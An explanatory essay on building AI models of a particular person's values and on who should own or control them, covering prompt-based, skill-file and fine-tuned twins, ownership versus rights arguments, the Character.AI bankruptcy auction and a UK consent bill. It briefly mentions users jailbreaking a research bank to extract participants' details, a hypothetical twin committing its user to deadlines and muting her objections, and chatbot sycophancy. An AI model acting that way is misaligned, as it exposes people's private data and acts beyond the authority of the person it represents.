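# Privacy, consent and ownership in building AI models of a person's values

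## What a personal value model is and how one is built

A personal value model is an AI system built from one person's data to predict or express that person's values, attitudes and choices. A user can ask it about abortion law, a job offer or chemotherapy, and it estimates what the person would answer. Most current versions use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given. The information about the person comes from interviews, survey answers, chats, emails or other records of their life.

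The field has no settled name for these systems. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) use their title phrase for a model of a specific person's mental states and dispositions, usually one that keeps updating from new data. In *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) prefer "digital duplicates", and list education, grief support and medical decisions among the proposed uses. Businesses tend to say "digital twin". Bonagiri and colleagues argue that these systems matter ethically because clinicians, employers or platforms may treat their output as evidence of what a person thinks, even if the systems are neither conscious nor accurate.

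### Where the boundaries lie

A film service that infers a customer's taste holds a recommendation profile, a record of what that customer is likely to click, watch or buy. Bonagiri and colleagues exclude such profiles, drawing the line where a system makes claims about someone's mind and somebody acts on those claims. Chi Onwurah MP (2026), who chairs the House of Commons science committee, uses a broader definition and also calls the preference models that platforms build from likes, purchases and streaming habits "digital twins". She sponsors the UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026), whose long title covers software that uses personal data "for the purpose of modelling the preferences or behaviours of a person", which includes film recommenders. The narrower boundary is better for telling the technologies apart, because a film recommender can't answer questions about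 its customer's views on subjects such as assisted dying.

A demographic persona is an invented respondent. A researcher tells a language model to answer as, say, a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio, and uses the answers to represent that segment of the population. Because the respondent is invented, the persona doesn't expose any particular person. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) points out that a researcher can combine models of real individuals to represent any segment, but cannot break a persona down into individuals.

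Voice and face clones copy how someone sounds or looks, but not their opinions. Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues report in *Who Owns My AI Twin?* (2026) that fifteen to twenty seconds of speech are enough for a convincing voice clone, and a few selfies for a likeness. They class such copies as imitation, the shallowest of four levels. The next three are simulation (modelling how the person reasons), emulation (acting on the person's behalf) and replication (trying to continue the whole person, perhaps after death). A personal value model starts at simulation. Jurcys and colleagues expect systems to move along this scale as they take in more data, so a product that only copied a person's voice at launch may later predict that person's decisions.

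### Putting the person in the prompt

The simplest way to build a personal value model leaves the language model unchanged. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used this method to model 1,052 American adults. Each participant first talked with an AI voice interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script of 99 questions, starting with the participant's life story, and added about 80 follow-up questions on average. Each participant spoke roughly 6,500 words. Participants then completed a long social survey and a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money.

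To get a prediction, the researchers' software assembles one long text. The text begins with an instruction to simulate a specific real respondent and to "answer each survey question exactly as this person would". It then gives the interview transcript, the person's other survey answers, or both, followed by up to four new questions with their answer options. The software removes the person's real answers to those questions, since otherwise the test would only measure copying. The language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) returns one answer for each question. The software sends the transcript again with the next batch of questions because the model retains nothing from the last one.

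A builder can also do without the interview. Kinzinger and Hartmann modelled 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed respondents for 41 years and holds more than 900 question-and-answer pairs per person from 2023 alone. Predictions were more accurate when the prompt contained the raw questions and answers than when it contained a written summary of the person. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose the panel because it resembles the data firms already have in customer databases and loyalty schemes. If the resemblance holds, a company could model its customers from data they provided for other reasons.

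With this method, the personal information stays in the transcript, an ordinary text file that is sent with each query to the computer running the model. If that computer belongs to an AI company, the company receives the transcript. A builder can avoid this by using an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own machines. The person can easily read the transcript and ask for changes. Deleting the file also deletes the personal model, apart from any logs that the host kept. Any saved predictions have to be deleted separately. Park and colleagues, for example, keep every simulated answer and let other academics apply for access.

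### Distilling the person into a file

A persona skill is a portable file of instructions, distilled from someone's messages or documents, that makes an AI agent act like that person. An agent is a language model with software tools for carrying out tasks. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a free program that makes persona skills in four steps. It was designed with a departing teammate in mind, one who would take years of judgement with them.

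1. A user names the target and supplies material. The program can import Slack and WeChat messages, email archives, PDFs and screenshots.
2. A language model extracts two kinds of content: how the person works (standards, rules of thumb for decisions, lessons from past projects) and how the person deals with others (tone, habits, limits).
3. The program writes each kind into its own editable text document and combines the two in a file called SKILL.md, which the agent loads. Further files record where the material came from, the version number and the number of corrections.
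4. The user installs the folder in an agent and corrects it in ordinary language. A remark such as "he would not say that" becomes a record of the scene, the wrong response and the right one, after which the program archives the old version and regenerates the files.

The user in the first step need not be the person modelled, and probably isn't when that person is a departed colleague. Zhou and colleagues write that responsible deployment requires "explicit participation", but they leave consent to a review outside the software. They do not claim that a skill faithfully reproduces anyone. Still, a skill holds decision rules drawn from one individual, and people install it to get that individual's judgement, so it seems to qualify as a personal value model.

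A personal value model can also be built much more simply. *CounterPersona* (2026), a study of defences against unauthorised skills, includes a single instruction that tells a language model to turn a dialogue into a skill file. The file should capture the speaker's preferences, decision tendencies and contradictions, without inventing biography or copying long passages. With *mimeo* (2026), the user can supply just the name of a public expert, and the program searches for the source material.

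A personal value model can be stored as a file of conclusions about the person, separate from the messages behind them. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the process as $T_u \to s_u \to y$, where the traces $T$ of a user $u$ become a skill $s$, and an agent equipped with that skill produces the output $y$. Deleting the traces leaves the skill file unchanged. Because the file works in many different agents, anyone who copies it has the complete model, and the person modelled may be unable to find out how many copies exist. Removing the model also requires deleting old versions from the program's archive. But the file is plain text, so a person who obtains it can read and dispute its contents.

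### Training the person into the weights

Fine-tuning changes a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Software gives the model a question along with background on the person who answered it, compares the model's answer with the person's, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats this over many examples. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, using a common resource-saving method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

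They divided the participants into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating so that each participant was tested once. The model therefore learned how other people's interviews relate to their answers, and it received the target person's own interview only in the prompt. Personal information ends up in both the transcript of the person whose answers the model predicts and an adapter trained on data from more than 800 other people.

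Builders also train models on one person's data. Jurcys and colleagues cite DigiDan, a language model trained on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Whoever holds such a model or adapter can delete it entirely. Removing one person's data from an adapter trained on hundreds of people is much harder, because each person's answers have changed many of the same weights and nobody can isolate one participant's contribution. The dependable method is to retrain without that participant's data. People also can't understand the weights by reading them, so someone who wants to know what the model has learned can only question it.

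### Who builds them, and why

Social scientists want to test survey questions and policies on simulated people before paying real ones, and the study by Park and colleagues was meant to make that possible. Market researchers want to do the same on a larger scale. The Next Web (2026) reported that the American pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 "agentic twins" in autumn 2025 to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. The supplier was Simile, a year-old Californian startup that markets such tests as faster and cheaper than ordinary market research, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026). Park runs Simile, and two of his co-authors helped found it. The Next Web also reported that Simile ran two-hour interviews with 1,000 people, which sounds much like the academic study, but Park and colleagues state that nobody has used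 or will use their interviews or simulations commercially.

Banks are trying the technique on their own customers. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a trial involving about 330,000 people, in which AI twins of customers helped tailor financial offers. Response rates rose for two kinds of offer, but the comparison does not isolate the AI's contribution.

Makers of personal assistants offer people a twin that can answer for them. Jurcys and colleagues describe "Paul AI", which acts as a copyright law expert. They distinguish it from the usual assistants that book tickets or write code, which don't represent anyone. For employers, an example is COLLEAGUE.SKILL, though it is a tool, not a record of a named company modelling its staff. Its public gallery listed 215 skills in May 2026, ranging from colleagues to celebrities.

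The clinical examples are proposals. Jurcys and colleagues cite plans for models that would predict which treatment a patient who can no longer decide would have wanted. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient, Diego, whose mental-health clinic tests possible interventions on a model of him before trying them on him. They ask whose account should guide Diego's care if he says that involving his family would do harm and the model predicts otherwise. An employer or a pollster with a good enough model would face much the same question.

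### The vocabulary of data protection

The terms used in arguments about these systems come from European law, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain largely kept after leaving the EU. *Personal data* is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes an interview transcript, or a line in a skill file about how a named engineer handles disagreement. *Special category data* gets stricter protection because it reveals things like health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Source material tends to contain a lot of it, sometimes even when nobody asked for it. For example, in an interview excerpt that Park and colleagues print with the identifying details removed, a participant who was asked about high school describes a childhood head injury and years of depression.

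*Pseudonymised data* lacks direct identifiers, but someone with additional information can still link it to a person. Park and colleagues replaced participants' names with pseudonyms, but an old classmate might still recognise a participant from their story. *Anonymous data* is data that nobody can reasonably trace to a person. The GDPR does not apply to it, so whoever holds data benefits from being able to call it anonymous. Park and colleagues do not claim that their interviews are anonymous, and they warned participants that complete anonymity "remains challenging".

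Legal *consent* is a free, specific and informed agreement that the person can later withdraw. It is one of several grounds for using personal data, so a company can sometimes proceed lawfully without it. *Broad consent* covers a described kind of future research before the particular studies are known. Participants in the Park study gave something close to it when they accepted that other academics might use the models of them. *Explicit consent* is an express statement of agreement to a specified use, and it is one of the grounds on which the GDPR allows the use of special category data. Onwurah's bill would require tech companies to obtain explicit consent before creating a digital replica of anyone in the UK, but it is unlikely to pass without government support, according to Howse (2026) in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*. These forms of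 consent fit awkwardly with source material that usually concerns more than one person, since chats include other people's messages and life stories describe parents, spouses and employers who have not consented.

### Four views on who should decide

The ownership view, which Jurcys and colleagues hold, is that the person modelled should own the model. The rights view, which Bonagiri and colleagues hold, is that the person should have enforceable rights over how others make and use the model, but not own it. The research-access view is that models of consenting people serve the public, and researchers should be able to use them under safeguards. The prohibition view, which Onwurah's bill represents, is that modelling a person without their explicit consent should be unlawful.

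## Who should control the model: ownership or enforceable rights

Whoever hosts a model of a person usually controls it. Jurcys and colleagues give the example of a video game avatar. A player may spend years on an avatar, but the game company owns it, and the player has only a licence to use it inside that game. Privacy laws let people see some of what a company holds about them, but Jurcys and colleagues regard this as an illusion of control. Under both the ownership view and the rights view, the host would lose some of its control.

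### The argument for ownership

Jurcys and colleagues divide an AI twin into a "ghost" and a "shell", after the anime *Ghost in the Shell*. The ghost is the personal data about what someone knows, has written and has lived through. The shell is the technology around it and the firm that supplies it. They estimate that a game avatar is roughly 90% shell, because the player only chooses among options the company has prepared, whereas most of an AI twin's value lies in the ghost. A person can move to newer software and keep the same twin, but an empty data store is worth nothing. Yet the law has elaborate rules for hardware and code and few for the data, so in practice the data belongs to the firm that stores it. Jurcys and colleagues think whoever supplies the ghost should own the twin.

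Jurcys and colleagues base their property claim on three tests that they trace to Roman law. An asset must have clear boundaries, be under its owner's exclusive control, and have value to the owner. Data scattered across the servers of a search engine, a shop and a hospital would fail the second test and probably the first. They therefore propose that people gather copies in a "personal data enclave", a locked store in the cloud or on the person's own device, and run AI applications on the data there. The enclave would give the data a clear boundary, and its password would give the person exclusive control. They acknowledge that the person would own only what is inside the enclave, not the copy that stays on a company's server.

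Their economic argument is that unclear ownership of personal data is a market failure. A few companies control the supply, and a newcomer with a better service has no lawful and reliable way to get the data. A single owner has reason to look after an asset, because they gain from improvements and bear the losses from mistakes. People who owned their data could license it to any developer they chose.

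This is a decent argument for having a clear owner, but it doesn't show who the owner should be. Jurcys and colleagues cite the Coase theorem, according to which well-defined property rights lead to an efficient result whoever holds them at the start, as long as bargaining costs next to nothing. By that reasoning, giving the platform clear title would be just as efficient. Their other argument, that a twin is an extension of someone's identity, does favour the person, but it is a moral argument, and the economic one can't replace it for people who reject it. Jurcys and colleagues acknowledge that most American and European legal scholars have rejected property rights in data. They reply that those scholars were considering data held on company platforms, before anybody could keep it in an enclave.

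Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, call the owner's proposed control "dominion". The owner could exclude others from the data, authorise particular uses and benefit from the value it generates, and would have the final say over the twin's use, transfer and deletion. Data would also be private by default, closed to everyone until the person opens it. Most services now collect data unless the user objects.

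Jurcys and colleagues add two conditions for twins. The host must not be able to cut a person off from their twin, because ownership means little if the host can end access at will. The person must also be able to move the twin to another host. Jurcys co-founded Prifina, a personal data company in San Francisco, and so has a commercial interest here, since such companies stand to gain if people need somewhere to keep the data they own.

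Joon Sung Park, who builds such models and led the study of 1,052 Americans, reached a similar position. He compares a model to a self-portrait and thinks that, like genomic data, it should belong to the person it portrays and be under their control. According to *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, his team let participants withdraw consent and kept an audit log for every model so that they could see what theirs was doing. These are good safeguards, but neither requires participants to own their models.

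The genomic comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds. After the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, its co-founder Anne Wojcicki and a nonprofit research institute won an auction for its customers' DNA data with a $305 million offer (Bloomberg Law, *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data*, 2025). The buyers accepted new limits on how they could use the data, but the company was the seller, and the customers had no title to the data that they could sell.

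### The argument for rights

Bonagiri and colleagues write that "ownership is the wrong frame". They defend the claim only briefly, but their two hypothetical cases help explain it. Diego, the patient whose clinic tests treatments on a model of him, never uses that model. His therapist consults it and treats him differently as a result. If Diego had legal title to the model, he would still need to know that the clinic runs simulations, what data it feeds in and whether an insurer sees the output. In the other case, Maya, a designer, gets a twin built from her emails, meetings and past projects. She is about as close to an owner as a customer can be, yet her twin commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have made bluntly. Her problem is how much the twin may do in her name, and owning it doesn't limit that.

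In place of title, Bonagiri and colleagues would give the person modelled enforceable rights:

- to inspect the model, including which data went into it and who sees its output;
- to correct what it gets wrong;
- to narrow what it may do, or pause it;
- to export it, with the relevant data;
- to retire it once it is out of date, unsafe or unwanted.

Someone could dispute the model by objecting that "this does not represent me" or that nobody authorised the use, without having to prove a technical fault.

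The person would also grant authority one purpose at a time, so that an organisation could not treat one signature as consent to uses the person never considered. Bonagiri and colleagues list seven separate permissions: collecting data, modelling the person's mind, simulating reactions, intervening, acting as the person's proxy, sharing with third parties and secondary use. Maya could let her twin draft messages but not send them. Diego could accept simulations that guide his treatment but refuse to let an insurer use the same model. If the clinic later wanted to use the model for something else, it would have to ask him again.

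Rights of this kind can also cover models that the person had no part in making. Bonagiri and colleagues use the term *shadow twin* for a model of someone built without their knowledge or meaningful consent. An employer or a political campaign, for instance, could build one from records it already has. Keeping the person's data in an enclave wouldn't prevent this, because the builder doesn't need that data. Fenwick and Jurcys would treat unauthorised duplication as a form of identity theft. That seems sensible, but such a prohibition would work just as well if nobody owned any data. People can't exercise a right to inspect a model they don't know about, so Bonagiri and colleagues also include a right to be told.

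Ownership also requires a definite thing to own, and whether there is one depends on how the builder made the model. When the model is a transcript in a prompt, the person's data is separate from the language model, so the person can keep the transcript and use it with a different one. A persona skill is harder to assign, because a colleague may have chosen the messages and made the corrections. An adapter trained on hundreds of people has no part that belongs to any one of them. Jurcys and colleagues treat technical methods as irrelevant to their argument because methods change quickly, but their own first test requires clear boundaries. A rule about permitted uses can still apply to an adapter that nobody can divide, but rights to correct it or delete one person's share face the same technical problem as ownership.

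### Selling a model of oneself

Fenwick and Jurcys count transfer among the owner's powers, so someone short of money could sell a model of their own judgement to a data broker, which would then have the right to exclude them from it. An employer could also ask for the model in the employment contract, as employers already ask for rights in what their staff write. The departing teammate for whom Zhou and colleagues designed COLLEAGUE.SKILL would be an obvious candidate for such a clause.

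Jurcys and colleagues have a partial reply, since they insist that no host may cut people off from their twins. If the same rule bound buyers, people could license a model but never give it up permanently. There is precedent for limiting sales, since people in most countries may donate a kidney but not sell one. However, ownership without the power to sell consists of powers to exclude, permit and delete, which is close to what Bonagiri and colleagues propose, so the two camps would then disagree mostly about terminology.

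People can also consent under pressure. An employee who is afraid to refuse to sell a model will probably tick all seven permission boxes too. Bonagiri and colleagues respond that people must be able to decline without losing access to work, education, care or public services, but that would be difficult to guarantee in a workplace where everyone else has agreed. The right to withdraw consent is a better protection. Someone who agreed because they needed the job can withdraw permission after leaving it, whereas someone who sold the model would have to buy it back, if the new owner were willing to sell.

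### Other people in the data

Much of the data in a person's enclave also concerns other people, even though, as Jurcys and colleagues argue, nobody else possesses the same combination. A two-hour account of someone's life, for example, will usually include a parent's illness, an ex-husband and a bad manager. Suppose two sisters exchange messages for ten years. Both have the full conversation in their enclaves, and each owns her copy. If one of them licenses a model built from it, she collects the fee but exposes her sister's secrets. The economic case for a single owner depended on the owner bearing the harm from her decisions, but here it falls on her sister.

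Defenders of ownership can rightly point out that owning something doesn't entitle the owner to harm others with it. The owner of a diary, for example, may still be liable for publishing what it reveals about a neighbour. But the neighbour is protected by their own right to privacy, not by the diarist's ownership of the diary.

Bonagiri and colleagues let "affected parties", such as the second sister, challenge a model, as the person it represents can. They also allow third-party rights to limit that person's power to pause, export or deactivate it. But they give no rule for settling the conflict. If one sister wants to export her model and the other wants the messages removed from it, somebody has to decide, and the likely result is an edited model that satisfies neither. I expect such disputes to be common, because so much of anyone's life involves other people.

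### Who makes the holder comply

Jurcys and colleagues criticize the rights approach of the GDPR and California's privacy act because it leaves companies as de facto owners of the data they have gathered and gives users qualified rights that some critics consider meaningless. Bonagiri and colleagues partly agree, since a right to correct a record works for a wrong address but is much harder to use against an inference buried in a model. They propose building the controls into the system. Software would tag data with its permitted purposes, contracts would bind later recipients, and logs would record which version of a model an institution consulted and who relied on the result. Independent reviewers would examine the riskier uses. These controls help only if someone can force a reluctant company to keep the logs and punish it for ignoring them.

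Ownership has the same problem. Legal title doesn't stop anyone from copying a text file, and a wronged owner has to go to court just as a wronged rights-holder does. The practical control in Jurcys and colleagues' scheme comes from the locked enclave, which people could have without any change in property law. The enclave is the most valuable part of the scheme, because a host that never receives the data can't sell it or lose it. This protection works only if the language model also runs inside the enclave, since the enclave can't protect a transcript sent to an outside company. A legislature that preferred rights to ownership could still require services to be private by default.

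### The Character.AI auction

On Character.AI, people talk to AI characters, some of which pose as therapists or doctors. The characters are not models of the users, but someone could build such models from the users' chats. The company's bankruptcy therefore raises the question of who controls intimate material like this when its holder runs out of money.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer user data, according to the anoni.net community's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for a sale, but the company's draft contract contained none of them, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

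In mid-November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder. The LLC offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some liabilities. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found no clause in the agreement requiring the buyer to keep existing privacy protections or limiting its use of the data. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. According to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge let the bid open the auction only if the company named the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

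Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) says the sale also included profiles, IP addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The buyer could have ignored requests to delete data and passed everything on to a new owner without telling users, the states or the court. The attorneys general also cited the privacy policy, in which the company told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

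Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a higher bid. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026) puts the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Character.AI denies that it is selling to a data buyer and says user information moves with the platform so people can keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories. The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

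| | Opening bid | What the states asked for | Winning bid, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors' chats | Included | Leave out, including chats that adult users wrote as minors | Accounts of users under 18 and their data stay behind |
| Adults' chats | Included | Leave out sensitive material | Included |
| Limits on the buyer | No limits on use or resale, and no duty to delete on request | Conditions that protect users | A commitment to "high safety and privacy standards" |
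| AI models | On offer | Leave out models trained on sensitive data | Included |

The announced exclusion is narrower than the one the states wanted. Under its wording, the buyer appears to get the chat history of someone who turned 18 last year, even though they wrote much of it as a minor.

Ownership would have given the users one advantage. A bankrupt company can sell its own property but not other people's, so when a repair shop fails, the customers get their cars back. If the chats had belonged to the users, the company would have had no right to auction them. However, the version of ownership that Jurcys and colleagues defend doesn't cover these chats, because they were on the company's servers and not in anyone's enclave. A user who had downloaded a copy would own that copy, but the company would still have auctioned the original. The proposal would have helped only if Character.AI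 had been built from the start to keep each user's history in that user's own store, which would have left the company with little to auction.

Ownership might also have made things worse. If the law had treated chats as property, Character.AI could have asked users to sign them over when they joined, and most people accept terms of use without reading them. Game companies already keep ownership of avatars through their terms. With a signed transfer, Character.AI would have had a stronger case for the sale than it had with a privacy policy that promised not to sell personal information.

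The rights view gives a more detailed answer. People gave Character.AI their chats to talk to its characters. A new operator that runs the same service for the same users arguably serves that purpose. Reselling the chats or building models of the people who wrote them does not, and each use would need separate permission under the scheme of Bonagiri and colleagues. The buyer would also inherit the duty to honour deletion requests. The opening bid failed on each of these points. The announced terms are better for minors, but users cannot enforce a commitment to high standards made in a press statement.

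Individual users probably can't be left to defend themselves under either scheme. The winning bid comes to about $1.50 per American account, which also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over an asset worth that little, or over a deletion request. In this case the resistance came from public officials. The attorneys general objected, the judge made the company name the backer, and the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, appointed a privacy ombudsman. The exclusion of minors' accounts appeared after the objection, though the company has not said that the objection caused it.

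Character.AI says it trains models on people's interactions, so removing the chats would still leave the models trained on them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, notes that a model may retain personal information from its training data, and that others can sometimes recover it. He wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models. The company has told its proposed buyer that it kept records of each model's data sources and the consents that applied, so an investigation looks feasible.

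The states cite earlier orders by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. In 2022 WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy data collected from children under 13 and any models built with it. The photo app company Everalbum had to destroy models built from its users' biometric data. Owning the models did not protect these companies from the orders. Such an order is a blunt remedy because it destroys the model for everyone who uses it, but returning or deleting the chats would leave the model intact.

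## When a model may be built: guarded research access or prohibition without consent

The dispute between ownership and rights is mostly about existing models. The research-access and prohibition views are about whether anyone may build a model in the first place. Both start from consent, but defenders of research access concentrate on what happens after people agree, while defenders of prohibition concentrate on people who were never asked.

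### What researchers could test

Social scientists can't run many of the experiments they would like to. A government can't try five versions of a benefit reform on the same population, and a health agency early in an epidemic has little time to recruit a panel and compare warnings. Researchers could test every version on the same thousand simulated people and discard the bad ones before any real person saw them.

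*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the first version of the study of 1,052 Americans. It suggests using simulations to study how a new policy would change economic behaviour, whether a change to social media would reduce political polarisation, and why some institutions keep people cooperating as a group grows while others don't. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) adds public health messages and reactions to economic shocks. According to Stanford HAI, Park hopes the simulations will help with climate and pandemic policy, and he thinks the likely benefits outweigh the risks.

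Sharing one bank would also mean interviewing fewer people than if each team built its own. Two-hour life interviews are expensive and intrusive, and one set could serve hundreds of studies. Other researchers could check a study by rerunning it on the same simulated people. Developers could use the bank to measure progress, as they once did in computer vision with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

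Defenders of research access can also argue that without such models, many researchers would fall back on demographic personas, which rely on stereotypes. In the 2024 version of the study, models built from a demographic description were 12.35 percentage points more accurate for the best-predicted political group than for the worst. For models built from interviews, the gap was 7.85 points. A ban on modelling individuals could therefore leave researchers with a method that misrepresents some groups more.

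How much the public would gain depends on how reliable the results are. In 2024 the simulated people reproduced the same four out of five experiments as the real participants, but with exaggerated effects. In an experiment on power and trust, the standardised effect was 0.33 among people and 2.97 among their models. The current version of the study uses a much newer language model, but Park and colleagues still advise checking effect sizes against human data before relying on them. For now, a bank like this seems more useful for choosing which ideas to test on people than for forecasting how many people a policy will sway.

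### Four safeguards and what they leave to trust

Under the 2024 plan, Stanford keeps the interviews on its own server. Outside researchers send questions to the server and get the models' answers without seeing the transcripts. Park and colleagues borrowed some of the safeguards from genome banks. In the worst case they describe, someone manipulates a model into producing a defamatory statement and attributes it to the real participant.

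Academics who sign a usage agreement can get combined answers to a fixed set of surveys and experiments. They can't ask a model where the person it represents grew up, and combined answers hide individual ones as long as the groups are large. But researchers can also request results for subgroups, including tiny ones such as Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, who make up 0.48% of the sample, or five people. Suppose four of them are women. If three of the five models answer yes when asked about owning a gun, and a second query shows that three of the four women's models do, then the man's model answered no. The plan sets no minimum group size, so somebody at Stanford would have to notice the problem and refuse the request.

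A researcher who wants to ask new questions and see each model's individual answers must explain the project's purpose and how it might harm participants. Stanford's review should screen out companies and people with no real project, but participants then depend on the honesty of the people it approves. Each model's prompt contains the full interview, so a question about childhood can reveal a town or an illness that identifies the participant. Park and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and they expect some users to try jailbreaking, or tricking a language model into ignoring its instructions. They considered requiring approval from the applicant's own ethics board but left this out of the plan, partly because machine learning researchers don't usually need such approval. As a result, the team that built the bank and wants people to use it also judges the applications.

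The third safeguard is an audit log of queries. It should deter some abuse, and it would show if someone had asked one model two hundred questions. But it reveals abuse only afterwards and only if somebody reads it, and it can't show what a researcher did with the answers. It's also unclear who can read it. Stanford HAI reported that participants could see what their models were doing. Park and colleagues describe a log that the team uses to monitor researchers, but they don't mention access for participants. Participants should have access because they have the strongest reason to look.

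Participants can withdraw, and the team promises to honour removal requests for 25 years "to the best of our ability". Removal stops future queries to a person's model but can't take back answers that another laboratory has already downloaded or published. Park set a higher standard when he told Stanford HAI that people should be able to remove their agents "from all contexts" in which they function. Keeping the models on one server makes that more feasible than handing out copies would, though it doesn't settle whether the team can technically erase every trace.

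These safeguards apply to researchers, not to the AI company that receives the transcripts with each query.

The current version of the study describes a more cautious arrangement. The code and combined results are open to everyone. Academics can apply for individual participants' survey answers, with names removed, and for the models' answers to the same fixed questions. The study's data statement doesn't offer custom questions. Leaving them out removes the riskiest form of access but also much of the benefit, because nobody can try out a new policy with old survey questions.

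### The argument against stealth twinning

The Stanford participants knew that researchers would build models of them, but *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, Onwurah's three-page proposal for her bill, is about people who were never told. She calls it "stealth twinning" when platforms and chatbot companies model people without asking, then use the models to predict behaviour, target advertising and, she says, sometimes groom people towards extreme behaviour.

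The best argument for prohibition is that a model gives the company holding it power over the person modeled. A company with a good model of a customer can try a hundred sales pitches on the model and show the customer only the one that worked. The customer has no such model of the company and doesn't know the pitches were tested. Chi Onwurah MP points out that a few platforms now hold models of billions of people, and that if they kept the same information in paper files, "we would accuse them of Stalin-like surveillance". She also cites Pope Leo XIV, whose first encyclical warns against this concentration of power.

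A rule requiring permission first also addresses shadow twins earlier than the rights view does, because a company must ask before it builds one. Bonagiri and colleagues would instead give people a right to be told about such models. Onwurah's committee had earlier proposed a milder remedy, a right to reset the algorithms that platforms use on a person, but the government didn't adopt it. A reset would in any case come after the profile had been used.

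The argument is strongest for children, who can't judge what they are giving away. Onwurah describes a child with an AI camera in the cot, then a smart toy, then a phone, and compares this to a stranger following the child with a clipboard and writing down every meal and television programme.

Some of her other charges are weaker. She blames stealth twinning for the sycophancy of chatbots, but a chatbot can flatter a user even if it has stored nothing about them. She also says the companies impersonate people, which describes a deepfake but not a list of film recommendations.

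### The bill and its prospects

Onwurah introduced the Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill in the House of Commons on 9 September 2026 under the ten minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. The UK Parliament record of 10 September lists the next stage, second reading, for Friday 13 November. Second reading is the first debate on a bill's principles. Fridays are the usual day for backbenchers' bills, most of which get no debate. Westminster Brief's *Business without Debate* reproduces a typical sequence, in which members call out "Object" to one bill after another, including bills on hospices and inflation targets, and each moves to a later Friday. A bill can be postponed repeatedly until the session ends, so Onwurah's probably needs government backing to become law. The drafting still matters, because a government that took up the idea would face the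 same choices.

Onwurah takes the standard of explicit consent from Article 9 of the UK GDPR, which covers special category data, but she would require it for every twin, even one built entirely from shopping records.

She provisionally defines a digital twin as an electronic representation of an individual, made to simulate "human appearance and/or cognitive performance". It must also have characteristics such as speech, knowledge, personality, values or preferences. This definition would cover a personal value model, but also a deepfake video.

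Under the proposal, children under 13 could not consent. The UK GDPR uses the same age for a child's consent to online services, and a clause that MPs debated in May 2025 would have raised it to 16 for social networks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). The proposal doesn't settle whether a parent could consent for a younger child. If so, the cot camera would be allowed once a parent pressed "agree". If not, the law would forbid anyone to model a ten-year-old's preferences, even to choose reading exercises.

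Onwurah suggests exemptions for educational research and for people who have died. The Stanford study would hardly need the research exemption, because its participants agreed to take part. The exemption would mainly help researchers who want to model people without asking them, so on this point the prohibition bill could allow more than the research-access view, which covers only consenting people. The exemption's scope would also depend greatly on whether "educational research" means research about education or any research at a university.

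The second exemption is odd given the foreign laws she cites. Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives people an inheritable property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. Her other examples are French criminal law on images and deepfakes, and a Danish copyright amendment on face, voice and body. All three protect how a person looks or sounds, so none is a precedent for requiring consent to model someone's preferences, which is the most original part of her proposal.

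### Three systems and a deepfake

The proposal's definition is one of three descriptions of what the law should cover, and they lead to different results. In her press release, Chi Onwurah MP says the definition will include any algorithm or model that contains people's preferences. The bill's long title, the formal statement of its purpose, covers software that models a person's preferences or behaviours.

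| System | Provisional definition | Press release | Long title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | Doubtful | Covered | Covered |
| Chatbot with memory | Depends on its use | Covered | Probably covered |
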